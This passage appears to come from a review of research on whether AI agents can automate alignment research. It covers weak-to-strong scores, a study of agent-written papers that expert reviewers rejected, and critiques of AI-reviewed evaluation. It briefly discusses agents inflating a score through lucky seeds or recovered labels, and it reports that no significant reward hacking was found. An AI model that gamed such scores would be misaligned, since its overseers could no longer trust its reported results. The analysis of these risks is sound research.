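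Bowkis and colleagues cite the April search as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people still choose the goal and agents optimize a metric. Their argument does little to weaken the claim that agents raised PGR, because the researchers had correct labels and could detect a wrong answer however convincing the method sounded. Lucky seeds and recovered labels could still have inflated the score, but testing on fresh questions would reveal this.

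The argument applies much more strongly to the conclusions people draw from the score. It is hard to judge whether success with two Qwen models is evidence about humans supervising a superhuman system, and there is no answer key to check that judgement against. If agents later design their own metrics, a flaw in one could lead to wrong conclusions in all the research that uses it.

The paper supports its case mainly with reasoning and examples. It doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, so it remains uncertain how much worse automation would make the problem.

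### How agents do without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. One was about the structure of language models' personas, and the other about detecting changes in tabular data that could make a model unreliable. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

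Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but they dropped promising ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to build its detector, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

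The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that judged each draft by the conference's standards. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the research. Another run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

This result weakens the idea that making many attempts can generally replace research taste. In April, an agent could try a doubtful idea and get a score within hours. Here it had to judge from incomplete evidence whether an idea deserved more work, and it often judged badly. Running a hundred agents might produce a good paper, but someone would have to find it among the others. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took an expert days.

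An accurate AI reviewer would remove that obstacle, and is roughly what Anthropic hopes weak-to-strong methods could produce. The AI reviewers in this study found many of the same faults as the human experts, but gave those faults no more weight than minor ones. Because both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

The human reviewers easily saw the failures, so these weren't the kind that Bowkis and colleagues fear most. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking, and the agents were more inclined to give up attractive claims than to invent support for them. However, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually likely to spot mistakes. More capable agents might write papers with less obvious faults.

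The evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, a view that could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. Six of the paper's authors work at the AI Security Institute, so the paper isn't fully independent of the one by Bowkis and colleagues. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

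### What both sides accept

Anthropic and its critics agree that agents can already do much of the engineering in AI research, and that they can make rapid progress when people give them a clear goal and a reliable score. Both also regard evaluation as the main obstacle to automating the rest, and neither would accept agents' results without human checks. Jan Leike, a co-author of the April report, is among those Bowkis and colleagues thank for reviewing or discussing their paper.

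Anthropic hopes that general weak-to-strong methods will make it possible to train agents on easier tasks and trust them on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure whether such training has worked without some way to evaluate the harder task. They suggest practising on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't. In a weak-to-strong experiment, non-experts would label research plans to train the student, and experts' judgments would provide the ceiling and the test labels.
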